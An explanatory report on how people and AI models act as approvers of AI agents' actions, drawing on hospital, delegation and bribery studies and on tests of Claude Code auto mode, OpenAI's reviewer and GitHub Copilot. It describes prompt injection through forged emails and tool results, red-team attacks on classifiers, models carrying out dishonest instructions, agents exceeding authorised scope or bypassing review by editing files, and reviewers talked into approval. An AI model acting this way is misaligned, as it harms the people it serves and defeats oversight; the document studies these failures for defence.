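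The colleague can also be a machine. Gizmodo reports an experiment by Cymek and others in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already checked the boards. An approver who knows that an AI agent has "verified the bank details" could well react the same way.

These results are another reason to split dual approval so that the clerk vouches for the invoice and the manager for the account, since neither can then leave their part to the other. A log that only records that both people approved the payment is weaker, because it doesn't show what each of them checked. Individual feedback is harder to arrange, since bad payments are rare and often discovered late. Airports partly solve this problem with software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images, so screeners see threats more often and detect more of the real ones. Planted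 forgeries could likewise keep a manager alert, provided the software stops every one of them before money moves.

### Nurses checking drugs

Hospitals can show what happens to a second check after decades of routine use. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. As they watched, observers noted whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether the check was independent or primed. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

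Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses, and nurses did one for over 93% of them. But the check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse shared information that could influence the other. A nurse might do this by announcing the dose before the colleague has worked it out. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete second check or none.

Where policy required a double-check, double-checking did not significantly reduce errors or their potential severity. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit or a slight harm is possible. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show much about the effect of independent checking. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

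Optional checks had better results. Policy let nurses decide whether to request a second check for another 1,577 doses, and they requested one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and potential severity was lower too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, and the colleague pays more attention as a result. But Westbrook and colleagues could not assign the checks at random, so the difference may instead arise because more careful or less hurried nurses ask for more checks. If the doubt explains the difference, a clerk's request for someone to look at a particular account number is more useful than a rule that sends every payment to the manager.

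Other hospital studies are inconclusive about whether a second checker reduces errors. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of very uneven quality. Of the three good ones, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff double-checked prescriptions. A second person may notice a gap in a chart more easily than a miscalculated dose.

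A signature also proves little about what the second person did. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff noticed or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards, so they were not generally careless. Yet they completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other items.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten these checks and what hospitals have tried in response. Nurses did so because they were interrupted, had too much to do, could not find a second nurse, worked in crowded medication rooms, or saw little risk in the dose. Training combined with visual reminders, regular feedback, and audits based on barcode scans all raised compliance, but only four of the studies examined such measures, and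 their evaluations were limited. Higher compliance would not have changed much in Sydney, where it was already above 90%. Zhao and colleagues advise hospitals to define what counts as an independent check, require one mainly where the risk is higher, and provide the staff and time for it.

One survey gives some reason to doubt that second checks should be reserved for risky cases. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no second check were not significantly more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug, which is odd if the checks caused the difference. The units that checked selectively may just have been better at reporting errors.

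Who does the checking also matters. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports on 230 hours of observation in three children's wards in England. Less experienced staff did the prescribing and verification there, while more experienced nurses gave the drugs. Zhao and colleagues add that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Similarly, a junior assistant who reviews payments proposed by the finance director's agent would formally count as an independent approver but might never refuse a payment.

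In drug checks, both nurses usually work from the same chart and label, so the second adds little new information. An independent approver with access to the supplier's records can add more, so the hospital results may understate what such a person would catch. But drug errors are mostly accidental, whereas a forger designs an email to survive inspection, and the clerk who believed it will sincerely repeat its story. Priming could therefore do more harm in an accounts department than on a ward.

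### Phoning the supplier

In the invoice case, a blind check would hide the proposed account number, the agent's explanation and the clerk's answer from the manager. The manager would see the supplier's name and the invoice number, and would have to say which account the payment should go to.

The supplier's file alone can't show whether the supplier really changed banks, because it would hold the old account number either way. The manager has to phone the supplier, using a number that the firm had on file before the email arrived. A forged email may well include a phone number that the forger will answer.

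The wording of the manager's question on the phone also matters. "Can you confirm that you've moved to the account ending 4417?" primes the supplier to agree, and whoever answers may say yes just to get back to work. If the manager instead asks the supplier to read out its current account number, the supplier can't simply say yes. The manager types in that number, and the software stops the payment if it differs from the one in the agent's tool call. The software should make this comparison because people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that they had ruled out a few minutes earlier. The manager would see the agent's explanation only after this comparison, when it may help to work out what went wrong.

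Even a blind check can fail if the manager relies on the same forged email as the clerk. Calling the supplier avoids this, unless the forger has already changed the phone number on file or got someone at the supplier to answer.

A call might take about as long as a hospital double-check. At 6.4 minutes each, calls for 1,000 payments would take one person nearly three working weeks, so most firms would not call about every payment. First payments to a new account are far fewer, and they are the ones a forger needs to get past the check.

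This method suits an account number because there is one right answer, which the manager can obtain separately. Many agent actions don't suit it. Nobody will write a code change a second time just to compare it with the agent's version, so the reviewer has to look at the proposal. Some parts of an action can still be checked blind. Before seeing the agent's command to delete old orders, a colleague could use the company's retention policy to work out which orders should go and count them. If the colleague expected 4,000 deletions and the command would delete 40,000, they would still have to ask the requester whether the agent misread the request or the requester meant something the policy doesn't cover.

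## Experiments on delegation, blame and joint responsibility

A requester's approval does not protect against a harmful request that they want carried out, however carefully they read the approval prompt. Suppose the firm requires a purchase order for the 48,000-euro invoice, none exists, and the clerk tells the agent to get the supplier paid today anyway. Economists and psychologists have used games played for small sums to study how people behave when someone else can do the dishonest part for them, and whether giving a second person a veto prevents the dishonesty.

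### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. Each report paid its number in cents, from one to six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number on the die, picking one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from (honest, partly dishonest or all sixes), or setting a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

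| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following written rules | about 75% |
| The program, learning from chosen examples | about 50% |
| The program, following the dial | about 15% |

In the first experiment, 597 people had no choice about whether to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, those offered the program could report for themselves instead, and about half of them chose to use it. Honesty rates among those who delegated were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

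Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Someone writing rules has to write that a 2 should be reported as a 6, while someone turning the dial can leave the method to the program. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the rule writers cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The percentages also depend on how Köbis and colleagues defined cheating. They counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as cheating, so a person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest only one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed 15%. The main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead, so the pattern is probably real, but the 15% exaggerates how dishonest the dial users were.

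The third experiment tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how requesters usually instruct AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote for human and AI agents asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the rule writers. There was no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a fourth experiment, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of this income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

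### Agents that refuse

Human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. In the die task, 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the instructor wanted. Even so, across the die and tax tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

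Of the warnings Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", and it worked best at the end of the user's message. After a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly complied with dishonest requests. A firm can't rely on a dishonest requester to add such a warning, so its software would have to add it or, better, block the forbidden action with a fixed rule.

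The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would refuse. No replication with newer models appears to have come out. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites research on dishonesty by both the person who delegates and the agent, and calls for more work on countering it.

If these results carry over to offices, handing work to an AI agent can remove an unplanned check. A clerk who asks a colleague to pay an invoice without a purchase order may be refused. If an AI agent simply complies, the firm needs an independent approver who can refuse. However, the human agents in the experiment were strangers to the people instructing them, and a colleague who shares an office with the clerk may find it harder to refuse.

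The requester-approves design might also discourage some harmful requests. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to "get this paid today" and the agent proposes entering a made-up purchase order number. The clerk would see that step in the approval prompt and have to approve it. Approving it is more like writing the rules than turning the dial, so a clerk who would rather not know how the payment gets through might back down. None of these experiments tested this effect, and a clerk intent on fraud would approve the step anyway.

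### Leaving the choice to someone else

Long before AI agents existed, people avoided uncomfortable choices by having others make them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants called principals either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them, over repeated rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least. A principal could therefore keep nearly all the money without personally choosing an unfair split.

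Köbis and colleagues found the same preference when people chose agents based on how they had reported past die rolls. Participants favoured dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Requesters who can choose their own approver may similarly look for a lenient one, so the firm should assign the approver.

Delegation can also protect people from blame. In another economic game, the first player either chooses between a fair and an unfair split or lets a second player choose. The people who lose out can then punish either player. When the second player chooses the unfair split, the first is punished less than for choosing it directly, and much of the punishment shifts to the second. In a later experiment, people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

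The only person who approves an agent's action can therefore still blame the agent. "The AI recommended it" may be a more effective excuse than "my colleague recommended it", and the agent has no salary or job to lose. But the excuse should be weaker for a clerk who decided to approve a specific payment than for the first player in the game, who gave up the decision entirely, especially if the approval prompt showed what was wrong with the payment.

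Delegating to artificial agents led to more prosocial behaviour in a collective risk dilemma, where members of a group have to contribute enough money between them to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The paper that reports this also cites contrary evidence, including a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human.

### Two officials and a bribe

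Under the four-eyes principle, at least two people must agree before a decision takes effect. Firms and governments use it against corruption because a briber then has to win over two people. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in a ten-round bribery game.

A player acting as a firm could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the offer, keep the money and do nothing in return, or keep it and do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders, which then received a smaller donation.

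Lone officials did the favour in 25% of possible deals. Pairs of officials did it in 47% of deals when each received the full bribe and in 42% when they split it. If two officials had decided independently, each at the lone officials' rate, both would have agreed in only about 6% of deals.

Each official in a pair first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and after that either could block the favour by continuing to refuse. When each official received the full bribe, they disagreed at first in 32% of deals but still granted the favour in 73% of those. When they split the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39% of deals and granted the favour in 53% of those. Only about 12% of the messages mentioned the harm to others.

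If the first refusal had been final, the pairs would have done the favour in about 24% and 22% of deals, roughly as often as officials acting alone. Approval software could apply this rule by sending a refused payment to a third person instead of letting the clerk persuade the manager to approve it. But managers sometimes refuse a payment because they misunderstand it, so the clerk needs some way to explain it.

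A manager who blocks a dishonest payment usually gains nothing by it, but an official in this game who accepted the bribe and then refused the favour kept the money. Refusing was therefore also the most profitable choice in any single round, and doing the favour paid off only because the firm might offer more next time. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out what would earn them the most over ten rounds. Two approvers with no stake in a payment have no such calculation to make.

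In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that the results of earlier experiments depended on whether the decision-makers could talk. Groups of three in China and Germany, who could talk, were no less corrupt than individuals. In an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, two potential bribers who could not talk both had to agree to pay. Requiring both to agree had no effect when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

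Horten, a student writing a seminar paper, then ran an experiment with 177 people to test the effect of communication directly. Two officials decided whether to accept a bribe, which went through only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both rejected | 25% | 38% |

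Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to give the same answer. This corresponds to a rise in correlation from zero to about 0.56 in the formula for two approvers' joint misses. The evidence is weak because participants played for snacks, the only harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper, and the statistical test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent. Still, it shows how a conversation between approvers could remove much of the protection a second veto provides, without making either of them more dishonest.

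### When both people gain

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied pairs who could both profit from the same lie. In each of 20 rounds, the first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and also reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. The second player's role was rather like an approver's, since the first player's report was worth nothing without a matching one.

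| Who played, and how the second player earned money | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest reports | 3.3 |
| One person playing both parts | 11.0 |
| Pair, both earning the value of the match | 16.3 |
| Pair, second player earning €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| Pair, second player earning €1 whether or not the numbers matched | 8.3 |

Pairs with a shared profit lied more than people who played alone. Half of the 20 second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen by chance. This included all five whose partner reported a six every time, but only five of the other 15, so one player's obvious lying seems to have encouraged the other to lie.

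The number of reported matches fell by half when the second player received fixed pay, and by a similar amount when the first player did. Even on fixed pay, second players reported more than twice as many matches as would be expected from honest reporting, although only their partners gained. An approver with no bonus at stake may still want to do a colleague a favour.

A British experiment with 236 people also found the effect of shared profit. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions covering 10,923 participants, and also found that people lied more when their partners lied. They lied more in later rounds, too, and when no third party was harmed.

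A clerk and a manager in the same department could easily be in the position of these pairs. They talk every day, expect to work together for years and may share a target for paying suppliers on time. An approver should be more willing to refuse if they come from another department, their pay doesn't depend on the payment, and they answer before hearing the clerk's case. Rotating approvers would make it harder for any two people to develop a tacit agreement, although a newcomer may know less about the supplier.

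### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability might make approvers check more carefully, but distrust of the system isn't enough to ensure that they do. In a solo version of Skitka's flight simulation, students thought the automated aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They could check each instruction against reliable gauges, yet they followed an average of 3.9 of six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

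In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students showed less of this bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this result in a thesis, alongside earlier findings that accountability can reduce other biases and encourage more complex thinking.

*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports less encouraging results with professional pilots. Holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A firm that requires a manager to sign for a payment therefore can't be sure the manager will feel responsible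 for it.

What approvers have to answer for probably matters too. A manager has more reason to check the account number if they have to explain how they checked it than if their boss asks only why payments are late, which encourages quick approval.

Sharing approval between two people can weaken this pressure. A clerk who approves alone can blame the agent, but not a colleague who should have noticed the problem. If a manager also has to approve, each can blame the other. But the agent's explanation has not yet influenced the manager's view. For honest mistakes, adding the manager is usually worthwhile, because people would have to become much less careful before two of them caught fewer errors than one.

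The value of a second approver is less certain for harmful requests. A manager who is willing to refuse the forbidden payment clearly helps. But pairs in the bribery and die games behaved worse than individuals, and a clerk who would have hesitated alone may go ahead once a manager approves. A manager who shares the clerk's interest in the payment could therefore be worse than no second approver. The manager should have to give a separate reason for approving, so that they can't use the clerk's approval as an excuse.

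### From cents to payments

Cheating fully in the die experiment earned participants an extra 25 cents, and nobody risked losing a job. Köbis and colleagues defend the task by pointing out that it predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. *Predictors of Bribe-Taking* likewise cites evidence that laboratory studies of corruption provide some information about behaviour outside the laboratory.

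However, *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of research on dishonesty, found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies, as did Leib and colleagues. The 2019 paper also found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results were more likely to be published. The true effects may therefore be smaller than the published ones.

The effect of larger sums is unclear. Weisel and Shalvi doubled the payoffs in their British experiment and saw no change in lying, but Leib and colleagues found more collaborative lying where incentives were higher. Both comparisons involved sums far below 48,000 euros. A larger sum makes fraud more tempting, but a clerk who commits it also risks dismissal or prosecution, which participants in these games did not. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to an AI agent may also leave more evidence than asking a colleague.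 A clerk who knows that the firm keeps a log may therefore be less willing to attempt fraud.

Most players in these games were also strangers of equal rank. In a firm, the person asking for approval may be the approver's boss, which could make refusal much harder than it was for human agents in the die task. But an employee can report a dishonest request to someone else, which players in the bribery and die games could not do.

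The games therefore give some evidence about which arrangements make dishonesty more likely, but they are a poor guide to how many clerks would ask an agent to break a rule. The case for making an approver's pay independent of the payment they approve is fairly strong, since the effect of shared profit appeared in two countries. The case for keeping the clerk and manager from talking is much weaker, because it depends largely on comparisons between different experiments and on one seminar paper. A ban would also stop the manager from asking the clerk which invoice they meant. Having the manager record a decision before they talk would keep most of the benefits of both the ban and the conversation.

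## Tests of a separate AI model as the approver

An AI model that reviews payments has no stake in them and no working relationship with the clerk, so it avoids two of the pressures that pairs of people faced in the bribery and die games. Its performance also doesn't seem to decline during a session, since the classifier that Anthropic compared with 1,053 testers blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as it did early on. But a model may lack the facts that would expose a bad action, or may make the same mistake as the agent.

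### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order in auto mode. It first applies rules written by the user or the firm, which can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so one Claude model reviews the work of another.

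Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons step by step. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, it raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The stages form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because either one can let an action through.

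When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary approval prompts return. These prompts go to the requester, who may already believe the agent's account, rather than to an independent approver. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

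### What the classifier does not receive

When Claude Code itself sends an action for review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads and searches. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The documentation describes these inputs only for requests that Claude Code sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review instead.

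Anthropic removes the agent's explanations "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It removes the results because any hostile instructions would arrive in them. A manager who sees the proposed payment but not the agent's explanation for the change of bank is in a similar position. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching unauthorised actions. When it showed the classifier only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

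OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's messages and tool results. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much a reviewer should see, which builders still have to work out.

OpenAI separates the roles for another reason. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action.

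Separating approval from action seems to help even when the same model does both. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation that had produced them. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one test, asking in the follow-up made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. The bias was weak or absent when another model had written the code. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may differ in current models.

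A classifier like Anthropic's would never read the forged email about the supplier's bank. Its input would include the clerk's request to settle an invoice and the agent's proposal to send 48,000 euros to an account the clerk had not mentioned. Anthropic's instructions treat details that the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so the classifier might well block the payment. But if the clerk had already believed the agent and typed "yes, pay the account ending 4417", the classifier would treat that user message as consent, even though the clerk got the account details from an agent that the email had misled.

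A clerk with a harmful request could use the same route. In Anthropic's settings, a specific instruction from the user overrides "soft" blocks but not "hard" ones, such as the built-in ban on sending private data outside. A firm can add its own hard blocks, for example on any payment without a purchase order. The classifier still has to interpret these, so Anthropic recommends blocking anything that must never run with a rule that acts before the classifier.

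### Checking the effect as well as the command

A reviewer that reads only text has trouble when the text looks the same in safe and dangerous cases. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because the projects define "clean" differently. They built 102 pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical, but the tool that the command started was destructive in one task of each pair and harmless in the other.

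The paper's own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the changes and undoes them if the reviewer rejects them.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
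| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reviewing predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than reviewing observed ones, but only because the reviewer treated everything as suspicious when it had only predictions. When it had the observed effects, it could tell the twins apart.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing its classifier with Caper cut this to 6.9%. The researchers had designed the tasks to expose this weakness, and they used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's default, so 62.7% is not an estimate of auto mode's ordinary miss rate. The comparison is still a strong argument for giving a reviewer evidence from outside the conversation. A firm can't get that evidence by rehearsing every action, though. It can test a file deletion in a sealed copy, for example, but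 it can't send 48,000 euros to a forger as a test and then undo the transfer.

### Outside tests

Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

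The combined figure could overstate the classifier's performance, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on. But on the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started with a 12% miss rate there too, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement appears to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% miss rate is weak evidence of how often auto mode misses those mistakes.

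Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare products on prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without an AI reviewer.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
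| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test gives better evidence about the agents than about Anthropic's reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, which left it almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's reviewer let more attacks through in total, but it stopped more than two-thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, particularly because the attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

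Later that summer, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that worked against auto mode.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. These led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those the user had not authorised. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier, mostly because the agent got the same result by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

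Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases and tested an early version, from April 2026, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's much lower ones. They do show that a model reviewer is weakest when it is unclear what the user has agreed to. Anthropic found the same weakness in the 17% of cases its classifier missed. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

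All of OpenAI's published figures come from its own tests. Its reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, and it approved about 99% of real requests from OpenAI's staff. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent, and that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

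### Approvals that count towards a merge

In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option that lets its Copilot reviewer give approvals that count. It is off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can limit it to particular files. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the code is ready, but this has no effect unless an administrator has turned approvals on. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

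A project that requires one approval could therefore merge code that no second person has read. If it requires two, Copilot could give one and a colleague the other. The colleague may then read less carefully, as people did when they thought a competent robot had already checked the circuit boards. Limiting Copilot's approvals to low-risk files, such as documentation, avoids much of this problem. Claude Code's default rules are stricter about what the agent itself may do. The classifier blocks Claude from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved.

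Missed faults matter more when a tool approves code than when it only comments on it. OpenAI accepted a modest fall in the share of faults its code reviewer finds in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. That is sensible when a person makes the decision and treats the comments as extra help. If a lack of comments counts as approval, each missed fault can go straight into the main code.

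### Whether one model is independent of another

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

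Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt both people and models more than others. These percentages also can't be used as r in the formula for joint misses, because they cover only cases where both models are wrong, whereas r depends on how often that happens. But they matter for a reviewer that checks an answer by working out its own. If the agent and the reviewer misread an invoice date in the same way, the reviewer won't find a discrepancy. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

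Using a reviewer from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did on the Helm questions, and nearly 7 points more often on the HuggingFace questions. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they still make.

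Newer studies test whether models favour models from their own family when grading written answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges from Google's Gemma family overrated other Gemma models on medical questions, while the Llama family showed no strong preference. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so an approval system can't fix the problem just by concealing which model proposed the action. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models favour model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that researchers have to account for answer quality, since a judge may prefer its family's answers because they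 are better.

Preferring an answer is very different from approving a dangerous command, and none of these studies measured how often an agent and its reviewer fail on the same action. The tests by Wu and colleagues come closer. They used an agent and a reviewer from different companies, and auto mode still let most of the hidden harm through because the reviewer couldn't see what the command would do. For a firm choosing a reviewer, access to separate evidence seems to matter more than whether the reviewer and the agent come from different companies.

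### Unstated wishes and answerability

A reviewing model cannot look up an intention that the requester never expressed, such as which orders count as "old". A stronger model could guess better, or notice that it is guessing and block the deletion, but if it blocks the deletion, somebody has to ask the requester. Model review can reduce the number of questions that reach the requester, but it cannot answer all of them.

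A firm also can't hold a reviewing model to account, any more than it can the agent. In auto mode there is often no explanation to examine, because most actions pass at the first stage, which gives a verdict without reasoning. A log can record that the classifier allowed the 48,000 euro payment. The firm still has to decide whether the clerk who started the agent or the administrator who left auto mode on must explain why nobody called the supplier.

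## Records and case reports from deployed coding agents

GitHub lets developers approve pull requests that they asked its coding agent, Copilot, to write, but it doesn't count those approvals towards the number that the project requires. Many projects require approval from an account other than the author's, which brings in a second person when a developer writes the code. But when Copilot writes it, Copilot is the author on record. Without GitHub's rule, the developer who asked for the code could approve and merge it alone, and the project's history would still show two names.

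The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals, because the requester can merge the agent's work alone. It also applies only if the agent has its own account. If an agent opens a pull request through a developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author, and the ordinary requirement that a different account approve the work applies instead. Neither requirement shows whether a person or an agent is using the approving account. If a project counts approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer, the other approval may come from that reviewer instead of a person.

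The rule also covers only the merge. Before that, someone usually has to click a button to let automated workflows run on Copilot's code, and these workflows can have access to a project's secrets. GitHub tells users to inspect the code before they click, but it doesn't ask for a second person to inspect it.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

The requester usually answers an agent's prompts alone while the agent is working. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

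Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless clicking than the 97% approval rate, because the researchers knew which command in the experiment was dangerous. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, but perfectly careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal.

The difference between prompts and plans is more informative. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so requesters can compare it with what they wanted, while a permission prompt often shows a single shell command whose effect is hard to judge. The 39% suggests that requesters do use their veto when they can judge what they are approving. But requesters also commonly reject a plan to ask for a better one, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake.

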